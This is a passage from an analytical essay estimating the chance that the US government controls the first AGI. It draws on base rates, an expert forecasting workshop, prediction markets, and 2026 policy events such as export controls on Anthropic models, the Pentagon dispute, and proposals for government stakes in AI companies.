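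So a ratio of one third is believable for someone who expects AGI soon, but one twelfth is much harder to justify. Even if the evidence were certain to appear under private control, it would have to appear in only about 8% of the futures in which the government takes control. The lack of any project, contract or bill might be evidence that strong if AGI were a few weeks away.

Several weaker pieces of evidence can have the same effect as one strong piece, since a ratio of one third and another of one quarter multiply to one twelfth. But multiplying them is valid only if each piece would be just as informative to someone who already knew the other. For example, private companies employ most of the leading researchers, own most of the computers and train the best models. These facts are closely connected, because companies that own the computers attract the researchers, who then train the models.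 If each fact has a ratio of one half, multiplying them would give one eighth, but the correct combined ratio may be nearer to one half.

Private companies' lead in AI may also be weaker evidence against government control than it seems. It counts heavily against a project inside a government laboratory. But we would also expect private companies to be ahead if the government were going to contract with the leading company or form a consortium of several.

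### Counting the private lead twice

The 23% rate for past AI systems is low because private organizations built most of them. A forecaster who gives this reference class a lot of weight has therefore already lowered the estimate of government control to account for the private sector's lead, and lowering it again for the same reason would count that lead twice.

The size of the mistake is easy to work out. Suppose the private lead deserves a likelihood ratio of one third, which is generous. There are two reasonable ways to take it into account and one bad one:

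- **As new evidence only.** Start from the 59.5% average of the four classes that leave out past AI systems, and apply the ratio. The result is 33%.
- **In the reference class only.** Give past AI systems 70% of the weight and apply no ratio. The result is 34%.
- **Both.** Start from that 34% and then apply the ratio. The result is 15%.

The first two methods give similar results because they serve the same purpose, although a different ratio or weight would make the results less similar. Using both cuts the estimate by more than half without adding any information.

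Evidence about AI can still count in full if the past systems do not reflect it. Examples would be a new law giving the government a copy of every powerful model, or a company's refusal to sell to the Defense Department. The Pivotal study's 28% reflects almost nothing about who leads in AI, so someone who starts there can apply a ratio for the private lead once.

People who expect government control can make the same error in the other direction. The 57% rate for dual-use technologies already reflects the government's interest in weapons, so a forecaster who starts from it should not raise it just because AGI would have military uses. A sudden military crisis over AI would be new evidence and could justify a higher estimate.

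## What forecasters predict

Eleven people estimated the probability of government control after seeing the IAPS study's five base rates. Their average was 34%, lower than four of those rates. Forecasters on Metaculus put the probability of a government project at 11%. The two groups answered different questions, but that explains only part of the gap.

### Who took part in the workshop

Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 candidates for the workshop in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, including people who had published relevant work, think tank staff, former officials and personal contacts. They scored the candidates on knowledge of the US government, knowledge of AI development and forecasting record, then invited 26. Eleven accepted. The organizers wanted about that many because groups gain little accuracy beyond six to 12 people.

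Six of the 11 were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy whose experience included the Defense Department, a Department of Energy laboratory, the CIA, the intelligence agencies' research office, and the public sector divisions of two large AI companies.

The organizers mixed superforecasters with policy experts because each group knew things the other did not. Superforecasters have exceptional records at predicting world events and have beaten subject experts on questions up to a year ahead, but few know how a federal laboratory gets its budget. Some of the policy experts knew that well but had never made a numerical forecast.

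Six participants are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their records. People who agree to spend an afternoon discussing a government AGI project may also take the idea more seriously than those who decline, which would raise the average.

### How the workshop ran

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which panel members make forecasts, see one another's answers and revise their own. Delphi panels traditionally work toward a consensus. Anderson-Samways and Delaney chose IDEA because it doesn't require one, and they thought an agreed number on such a hard question would give a false sense of certainty.

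The session took three hours online, with a facilitator from RAND:

1. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster, trained the participants in making forecasts and judging their own uncertainty.
2. The organizers clarified the definitions, which participants had read beforehand.
3. Each participant privately entered a forecast and the reasons for it in an app.
4. The app showed everyone's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, and participants could revise.
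5. The organizers presented the historical rates and the regression tool for the first time, and participants could revise again.
6. Participants discussed their disagreements aloud.
7. They entered their final forecasts, which the organizers later averaged.

All the forecasts assume that AIR-10, the system that speeds up AI research tenfold, first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. The organizers set a deadline because nearer scenarios are more useful to policymakers, and because forecasting gets harder as the world changes.

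Each participant gave a median and a 90% interval. An interval around a probability has no obvious meaning for an event that can happen only once, so participants were asked to imagine a perfectly rational superforecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a range that they were 90% confident would contain that person's answer. They practiced by guessing what Metaculus forecasters thought about questions such as whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2026.

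### The 34%

The professional forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney tried three other, more complicated ways of combining the answers, one of which ignored the participants' intervals, and the results were not dramatically different.

The gap between the groups may not mean much, because with only five experts, one person lowering a forecast by 30 points would lower that group's average by six. The forecasters' 28% matches the base rate in *Will the US Government Control the First AGI*, but this is a coincidence, since the two figures answer different questions.

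National security was the main reason participants gave for expecting a government project. Three participants thought such a project would become more likely if China seemed close to matching or overtaking the United States in AI.

The forecasters gave more reasons against government control. Four expected officials to prefer a supporting role, either because they favor free markets or because the government lacks the expertise. Four, possibly including some of the same people, thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. One participant doubted that officials would notice when labs crossed the threshold: "I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention."

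That last objection applies more to AIR-10 than to AGI. A tenfold speedup in research happens inside a company, and outsiders might learn of it months later. A system that could design weapons or run a cyberattack would be much harder for officials to ignore. The workshop's 34% could therefore be too low for a later, more visible system, though a private company might already have the earlier one by then.

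### The five forms

Participants also divided the 34% among the five possible forms of a government-led project.

| Form | Probability | Share of the 34% |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories | 14% | 41% |
| Single private contractor | 9% | 26% |
| Government laboratory | 4% | 12% |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% | 12% |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% | 9% |

The five forms are meant to cover every case without overlapping, so each participant's five answers should add up to their overall forecast. The totals matched exactly for seven participants, were within one point for three more, and were off by eight points for one.

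The **consortium** came first largely because four participants thought the government would not want to pick a winner among several strong companies, and a consortium would let it use talent from all of them. One participant mentioned OpenAI's "merge and assist" clause, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-minded project and start helping it if that project gets close to AGI first. But two participants pointed to rivalries between the companies, and two doubted that the administration wanted to coordinate a large public-private effort. The broad definition of a consortium also explains some of the 14%.

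A single contractor would be simpler to arrange. Two participants thought companies might welcome a contract because they are already trying to build such a system, and the government could offer money and some legal protection. A company worried about safety might also sign to gain a say in the project's pace, or to avoid harsher treatment later. But the government would have to favor one company over its competitors, Congress would have to provide the money, and one participant expected a contractor's computer security to be worse than a government laboratory's.

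Four participants objected that government laboratories are far behind the companies in computing power and especially in talent, and are not trying to catch up. One suggested a drastic solution, in which the government bans AGI research at private companies and hires the people who lose their jobs.

A sudden disaster was the most plausible trigger for nationalization. Three participants thought the public and industry lobbyists would oppose it, and one warned that employees might resign in protest, leaving the government with computers and a half-trained model but few people who knew how to finish it. Two thought officials were more likely to take over a company after seeing a finished system, which would be too late to count. One pointed out that none of the historical cases was a nationalization, though that could be chance.

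**Legal compulsion** got the lowest figure, although five participants agreed it might happen if a military adversary developed very advanced AI and the government had to react quickly. The government's use of the Defense Production Act during the Covid pandemic was a recent, smaller precedent. But two participants pointed out that compelling a company makes little sense if it already wants to build the system.

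Consortia and contracts together account for 23 of the 34 percentage points, so the participants who thought government control plausible mostly imagined officials directing private companies, much as the Army directed DuPont. Nationalization and legal compulsion account for only seven points, so someone who rules out a forced takeover would still have a probability of 27%.

### Military control

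Participants gave a 46% chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, if there were one. The policy experts averaged 53% and the forecasters 40%. Multiplying 46% by the 34% chance of a government-led project gives roughly a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control, given an American AIR-10 by 2035.

In the historical cases the figure was 77%. The participants never saw it, because the organizers had not yet sorted the cases that way.

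The argument for military control is that national security would be the government's main reason for starting the project, and that the Defense Department has a large budget with bipartisan support and long experience with advanced technology. But the Department of Energy has more powerful computers and knows how to work with the private organizations that run its laboratories. Military control could also exclude the foreign researchers AI companies depend on, and officials might dislike how it would look to the public.

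The 77% is based on past government projects, and many of the largest had one military purpose. AIR-10 would be a research tool, and one participant suggested that the Defense Department was more likely to control a later version adapted for military use. That is a good reason to forecast less than 77%, but 31 points less is a large drop for participants who had just named national security as the main reason for the project. They might have given a higher forecast if they had seen the 77%.

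### What the base rates changed

The historical rates led eight participants to raise their overall forecasts. Five participants raised their forecasts for a consortium at that stage, more than did so for any other form of control.

But the first forecasts predicted the final ones closely. For the overall question, R² was 0.9, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship between the two sets of forecasts) to 1 (a perfect one).

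A high R² shows that participants who started with higher estimates tended to finish with higher ones, but not that their estimates stayed the same. If three participants moved from 10%, 30% and 50% to 20%, 40% and 60%, R² would be exactly 1 even though everyone had moved ten points. Anderson-Samways and Delaney separately report that the changes were fairly small on average. The average width of participants' intervals went from 48.9 points to 50.1, so they did not become more certain.

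Some of the changes also seem to have been temporary. Participants' first forecasts had a correlation of 0.96 with their forecasts after seeing the historical rates, and about 0.95 with their final forecasts. The correlation between the forecasts after seeing the rates and the final ones was lower, at 0.86. Most likely, a few people changed their forecasts when they saw the data and changed them back during the discussion, though with 11 participants one person could produce much of this pattern.

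The final average was 34%, compared with the regression tool's 59%. Moving from 59% to 34% requires a likelihood ratio of about 0.36. The participants may have thought that present facts about AI justified this ratio, or they may have largely ignored the counts and kept their initial estimates. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The participants may have changed their forecasts only slightly because they already knew the best-known cases, such as the Manhattan Project. They may also have been anchoring, or staying close to the numbers they had first written down. A better test would show the base rates to a random half of the participants before their first forecast and compare the two halves. In this workshop, participants saw one another's forecasts shortly before they saw the base rates, so even when people changed their forecasts, it is hard to tell which of the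 two influenced them.

Because the historical counts had little effect on participants' views, the workshop's 34% is partly separate evidence from the historical rates. But the 11 participants had read much the same material and followed much the same news, so their forecasts are worth far less than 11 independent estimates.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney concluded that the disagreement is hard to resolve, and noted that forecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much larger exercise, had not converged much either. They warned readers against relying on intuition, because a quick guess is especially likely to be wrong on a question that divides specialists. Their warning is reasonable, but it supports a wide range of estimates better than it supports 34% in particular.

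### How far to trust such forecasts

Nobody knows whether the IDEA protocol works for questions that take a decade to settle, because it is too new to have a long record. Two studies suggest that the older Delphi method can be accurate over decades, and another found some long-range accuracy among superforecasters. The superforecaster study used data collected for another purpose and covered only things that rarely change, so its findings may not apply to a major change such as a government takeover of an industry's most valuable project.

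Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of AI progress against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

The policy experts' 40% is not necessarily more trustworthy than the forecasters' 28%. The experts Todd had in mind knew about AI, while those in the workshop knew mainly about government, and predicting how fast models improve is a different skill from predicting what officials will do. Four participants thought an early AIR-10 would leave the government too little time, so a forecaster who wrongly expected slow progress might go below 28% after learning of the mistake.

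AI systems may eventually provide a second opinion. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is still unclear whether they can handle conditional questions like the workshop's.

### Metaculus and the betting markets

Forecasters on Metaculus estimate the chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project (*Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, 2021). The question doesn't specify a country, so a Chinese state project would count. The forecast was 10% in February 2025 and 11% on Metaculus's question list of October 26, 2026. On a companion question in that list, forecasters gave an 87% chance that the group would belong to a for-profit corporation.

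Those two answers can both come true, because a for-profit company working under a Defense Department contract could also be part of a government project. So the 87% is evidence about who will employ the researchers, but only weak evidence about who will be in charge of them. The forecasts in Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which gave Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic a combined 74%, have the same limitation, since any of the three could build AGI as a government contractor.

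Small changes in wording have made little difference. An earlier version of the government question on Metaculus, about a "nationalized organization," stood at 12% in December 2024. In Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), the government's share was 15% in July 2025, or about 14% when the six answers, which added up to 106%, are scaled to 100%.

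Other forecasts are about the US government in particular, but not about the first AGI. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any American AI company or project before 2029. The forecast was 20% in 2025 and 23% in June 2026. *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, a play-money market with very few traders, also gave 23% in September 2025.

Kalshi, a prediction market that uses real money, has a similar question with a deadline one year later. Its price implied a 37% chance in March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026). Octagon AI, which publishes summaries of such markets, reported 40% in June. The use of real money gives little extra reason to trust the price, because traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, each worth at most a dollar. In April the price fell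 nine points and rose nine points two days later, and no one identified a reason.

The highest figure is a 75% chance of "soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company, from three forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024).

The table lists the forecasts with what each one covers.

| Forecast | Value | What counts | Condition or deadline | Forecasters and date |
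|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS workshop | 34% | US government decides when development starts and stops, and acquires the system | AIR-10 first built in the US by end of 2035 | 11, published 2025 |
| IAPS workshop | 46% | Military or intelligence control | A US government-led project builds the first AIR-10 by end of 2035 | 11, published 2025 |
| Metaculus | 11% | First AGI comes from a government project, any country | None | 97, October 2026 |
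| Metaculus | 87% | First AGI comes from a for-profit corporation, any country | None | 129, October 2026 |
| Metaculus | 12% | First AGI comes from a nationalized organization, any country | None | 69, December 2024 |
| Metaculus | 15% | A government group develops the first transformative AI, any country | None | July 2025 |
| Metaculus | 23% | US government takes control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | 111, June 2026 |
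| Play-money market | 23% | US government owns or controls a major AI laboratory | Before 2029 | Very few, September 2025 |
| Kalshi, via Octagon AI | 40% | US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | 419 contracts, June 2026 |
| Metaculus | 75% | "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company | Before 2030 | 3 |
| Metaculus | Median February 2028 | Launch of a Manhattan- or Apollo-style AGI project, any country | None | 91, October 2026 |
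| Metaculus | Median November 2030 | First general AI system, any developer | None | About 1,900, October 2026 |

### Why 34% and 11% are so far apart

The ratio between the two main forecasts grows when both are converted to the chance that the US government controls the first AGI. The workshop's 34% assumes that the United States builds AGI first. If the chance of that is 90%, the figure falls to 0.9 × 34% = 31%. Metaculus's 11% covers every government. If three of those 11 points belong to China and other countries, 8% is left for the US government. The workshop's forecast is then about four times Metaculus's, up from about three times before the adjustments.

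Part of this difference comes from how "government project" is defined. Under the workshop's rule, a company that builds the system on its own premises under a federal contract can count as government-led, though many people would not call that a government project. Excluding the contractor and legal compulsion forms of government leadership leaves 22%, or 20% after allowing for the chance that another country is first, and both are still more than twice 8%.

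The rest is probably a real difference of opinion between two groups that formed their views differently. The workshop organizers chose people who knew the government, showed them historical cases and had them explain their reasoning. Metaculus forecasters choose their own questions and may spend only a few minutes on each. They also have little reason to return to this question, because it may not resolve for years and its scheduled resolution date is the end of 2099.

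The two workshop participants with the lowest final forecasts gave intervals of 0% to 35% and 1% to 40%, both of which include the Metaculus forecast of 11%.

### Starting first and finishing second

Metaculus forecasters expect a giant AGI project to start before AGI arrives, but they give governments only an 11% chance of building it.

| | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
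| Manhattan- or Apollo-style project launched | July 10, 2026 | February 19, 2028 | July 2033 |
| First general AI system announced | March 26, 2028 | November 8, 2030 | October 2036 |

The medians are almost three years apart, but both forecasts are so spread out that the order is far from certain. There is a 25% chance of AGI by March 2028, and only about a 50% chance that a project will have started by then.

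To estimate how often the project starts first, we can split the AGI forecast into its four equally likely periods and read off the chance that a project has begun by the time AGI arrives in each. This gives very roughly 40%, 55%, 70% and 85%, which average a little over 60%. If a government can build the first AGI only through a project of this kind, then:

Chance that the project succeeds first, if it starts in time = 11% / 62.5% = 18%

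The calculation treats the two dates as unrelated, but they aren't, since rapid progress toward AGI might frighten a government into starting a project. Still, any similar numbers would give the same basic result. Metaculus forecasters seem to think a government project would probably start in time and then usually fail to build the first AGI.

A government project might start too late to build the first AGI. The first bomb test came 34 months after Groves took command of the Manhattan Project. If a government AGI project began in February 2028, the median forecast, and took as long, it would finish in December 2030, a month after the median forecast for AGI. It would also be competing with companies that had started many years earlier.

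A project can also be huge without putting officials in charge. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* identifies three features that people usually seem to mean by the phrase: the government starts the project, private computing resources are combined, and spending on computing reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. A project could have all three without the government acquiring the finished model. Officials could combine the companies' data centers and pay for more, while the companies still decided what to train and release. Such a program might count as a new Manhattan Project, but it would not meet the build-and-acquire rule.

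At least some Metaculus forecasters had also evidently not updated their answers. In late October, the forecast for a project's launch still put a 25% probability on dates before July 10, 2026, although that date had passed and the question was still open.

Forecasts made a year apart support the same conclusion. In October 2025, the median forecast was November 2027 for *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) and October 2033 for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). Those dates would have given a typical government project a head start of nearly six years. By October 2026, the project's date had moved later and AGI's had moved almost three years earlier, which cut the head start by more than half. This should have lowered the predicted chance of a government finishing first, unless forecasters had also become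 more confident in government projects. The prediction stayed at 11%, and only three more people had made a forecast.

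## What the US government controls in AI in late 2026

In 2026, US officials pushed Anthropic into switching off its two newest models, barred the company from military contracts, set up a program to test models before release, and talked about owning shares in AI companies. The historical rates reflect none of this, so a forecaster can treat it as new evidence. But no publicly known arrangement meets the build-and-acquire rule, which requires officials to decide when development starts and stops and to acquire the finished system.

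| Action or proposal | Do officials decide when training starts and stops? | Do they get a model to use as they wish? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | No | No |
| Federal testing before release | No | No, only temporary access |
| Defense Department contract with Anthropic | No | No, the company restricted its use |
| Genesis Mission, a federal program of AI for science | Possibly, for its own research projects | Possibly, but it is not a project to build AGI |
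| Government stake of 5% in each leading company (proposed) | No | No |
| Public ownership of 50% (proposed) | Only if the shares carried enough votes or special rights | Not automatically |

### The June export controls

The most forceful action came on June 12, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night.

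Officials had reportedly acted on a warning from another US company. Researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave users access to the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

On June 26, Commerce loosened the controls by letting certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls entirely four days later, but kept the option of reimposing them. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

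For 18 days, officials decided who could use a leading company's best models. But they did not receive the models themselves, and they had no authority over whether Anthropic trained the next one. They might have slowed that work by keeping foreign researchers away from the company's best tools, but that is much less control than deciding whether the work goes ahead.

The legal basis for the controls was shaky. Commerce cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown pointed out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, the department had concluded that using software remotely is not an export. A bill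 before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, and the case was still pending when the controls ended.

Anthropic complied within hours anyway. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, without needing a letter, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process was not "optimal." Officials therefore have more practical influence over these companies than settled legal authority, at least over model releases.

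### Testing before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners.

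Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorize mandatory licenses for developing or releasing a model. Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft on May 21. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to PBS News. The new version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Tech Policy Press, making it weaker in at least that respect.

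Access on these terms falls well short of acquiring a model. The access is temporary, and the order calls for limits on how officials use and disclose what they receive. Developers may ask for a ruling on a model they are still building, but the order gives officials no power to stop the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also describes a presidential memorandum of June 5 that directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, though the agencies would still be customers.

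It is hard to tell how well the testing works. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the framework, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the measures or the starting date. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes.

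The White House may also be seeking closer contact with federal AI testers. Officials at the Commerce Department's center for AI standards had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story that PBS News published in November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This could help a president learn of a powerful model sooner, but it adds no authority over the companies.

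### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides later fell out because the department wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

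After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 under two separate laws. Two courts then reached opposite conclusions. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with it.

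On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that a company does not become a supply chain risk under the law by openly enforcing limits on how its product is used.

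The case may not be over. Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), and Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to hear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The dispute is good evidence that the Defense Department was buying a service. If it had acquired the models, as the build-and-acquire rule defines acquisition, it could have used them as it wished, and there would have been little to negotiate. The department also had no say over their training.

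The dispute alone should not move a forecast far, because it could make government control more or less likely and neither effect is clearly larger. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which gives other companies a reason to accept whatever terms the military offers. A contract that gave officials a model for any lawful use would be a step toward a government-led project. But Hegseth excluded Anthropic when it refused, whereas a government intent on controlling the best models might have tried to compel it. Excluding a leading developer also makes a joint project with it less likely while the dispute lasts.

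### The Genesis Mission

The federal government leads one large AI program, the Genesis Mission. The White House announced it in November 2025, and the Energy Department runs it with the aim of using AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it and selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

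If all the money went to those projects, each would get about $18 million on average. That can pay for a lot of chemistry or physics, but Amazon's capital investments alone this year are 44 times the mission's total. The mission also has a different purpose, which is to apply AI to scientific problems. Officials may well start, stop and own many of these projects, but that does not give them control of an AGI.

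Genesis is therefore only slight evidence that the government will run an AGI project. It gives the Energy Department practice in running a national AI program, and a larger program could grow out of it. But its $5 billion is about 5% of what one year of the Manhattan Project would cost at the same share of today's GDP. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If those reports are right, even this sum is hard to find within existing budgets.

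### Shares in AI companies

Public ownership of AI companies became a serious topic in June 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Vermont senator Bernie Sanders asked who would own and control a future shaped by AI. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* describes his proposal, a national investment fund that would hold 50% of the stock in companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

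Days later Trump said the government might take stakes too. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, described a broader version, in which every leading AI company would give 5% of its equity to US sovereign funds. A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

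Trump gave his clearest answer in an interview that TIME published on October 1. According to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026), he said he would not nationalize the leading labs. When the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He boasted that the government had made about $60 billion on its 10% stake in Intel.

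Stakes of this kind are no longer unusual. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the White House already holds stakes in 20 private companies. Some are "golden shares," which typically let their owner veto certain decisions.

An ordinary 5% stake would give the government money and perhaps some information, but no control. A single golden share could matter much more. If it let officials veto a training run, it might nearly meet the start-stop condition, though they would still need a right to the finished model.

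The Sanders plan is harder to classify. A fund with half the votes could pass the half-of-decisions rule. Under the IAPS study's definitions, a laboratory belongs to the government if an agency owns most of it, so a stake of exactly half would fall short. If the fund only collected dividends and left the managers alone, it would fail every test. Still, a government that owned half of several rival companies would be well placed to merge their projects into a consortium, the form of government control that the workshop participants thought most likely.

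Trump's refusal to nationalize is weaker evidence than it looks, because his administration's positions on AI have changed quickly. He rejected a draft of the executive order, then signed a version of it 12 days later. That order ruled out using its testing provisions to create mandatory licenses, but 10 days later Commerce imposed a license requirement on Anthropic under a different law. Trump's term also ends in January 2029, possibly before anyone builds an AGI.

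### What the law allows

A president who wanted to direct an AGI project could start with the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include reserving data centers for one project.

Officials could use the Defense Production Act to create a government-led project if they ordered a new system, controlled its training schedule and received the trained system. But the act works best for goods that a company already sells. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. An AI company could argue that it sells access to its models, not the models themselves, and that its limits on military use are among its regular terms. It is unclear how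 a court would rule on either argument, and the department could change its rules.

Seizing a company is harder. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it, so by Jackson's reasoning Truman's power was at its weakest.

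Wilson was in a stronger position when he took over the radio stations in 1917, because Congress had passed a law allowing it five years earlier. The Communications Act of 1934 still gives presidents a similar wartime power over communications facilities, but a data center that trains AI may not count as one. A president who respected *Youngstown* would therefore probably want a new law before seizing an AI company, and Congress could take longer to pass one than the company needed to finish its model.

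A president might also seize an AGI and let the owners sue. The Supreme Court decided the steel case about eight weeks after Truman's order, and the owners got their mills back. An AGI would be much harder to give back, because in eight weeks officials could copy it, study it and use it. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but nobody could undo what they had already done with it.

Even a lawful seizure would be expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property that the government takes for public use, which normally means its market value. The Supreme Court applied this to a coal mine the government had taken over during the Second World War, and ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. A model's weights would probably count as property too. Buying half of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $500 billion, or 100 times the commitments to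 the Genesis Mission. Congress might try to collect the stock as a tax instead, but companies would almost certainly challenge a tax aimed at a few of them.

Owners can sue for compensation after the government takes their property, so the cost would not necessarily delay a seizure in an emergency. The cost mainly makes Congress less willing to authorize a seizure in calmer times. Contracts avoid most of these problems because the company agrees to the terms and the government pays for the work as it goes. The law is one more reason to expect any government-led project to resemble DuPont's contract work on the atomic bomb more than Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

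### Control without ownership

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), the AI policy researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the government would probably not take over AI companies outright. They expected it to gain control gradually, adding more and stronger policies as its national security concerns grew. Officials could end up with a great deal of power over the companies without owning them.

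Adam Thierer uses the term differently. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he uses "soft" nationalization to describe the government taking equity stakes or a share of the profits. That can mean ownership with little control, nearly the opposite of what Cheng and Katzke described. A forecast of "soft nationalization" is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which meaning is intended.

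Events in 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's prediction fairly well. The government first asked for voluntary access, then restricted two models, and then lifted the restrictions in return for promises that also cover future models. Officials could use the agreement with Anthropic to ask for more each time the company has a new model to release.

But the government's power over AI can grow for years without meeting the build-and-acquire rule. Many policies that people would reasonably call soft nationalization, such as security inspections or limits on who may use a model, give officials neither authority over training nor a copy of the model to use freely.

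If we would expect an intervention like the export controls in 60% of the futures in which the government goes on to control the first AGI, and in 40% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. That would raise the probability of government control from the Pivotal study's 28% to 37%. A much higher ratio would be hard to defend, because a government that intended only to regulate private companies might have imposed the same controls. The testing order and the Pentagon dispute should not each get a full ratio of their own, since all three came from one administration's worries about national security within a few months.

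### Political support for a takeover

Nationalization now has open supporters. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he complained that many readers had mistaken this for a proposal to bail out the companies, when he wanted the government to expropriate them.

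Thierer opposes every form of government ownership. He argues that it would weaken competition and replace markets with political decisions about which companies and technologies deserve support. He prefers broad taxes or general regulation. But he acknowledges that the range of acceptable AI policies has shifted several times, and that proposals he considers extreme are "back on the menu." Because he opposes these proposals, his account is somewhat better evidence of a change in politics than a supporter's would be.

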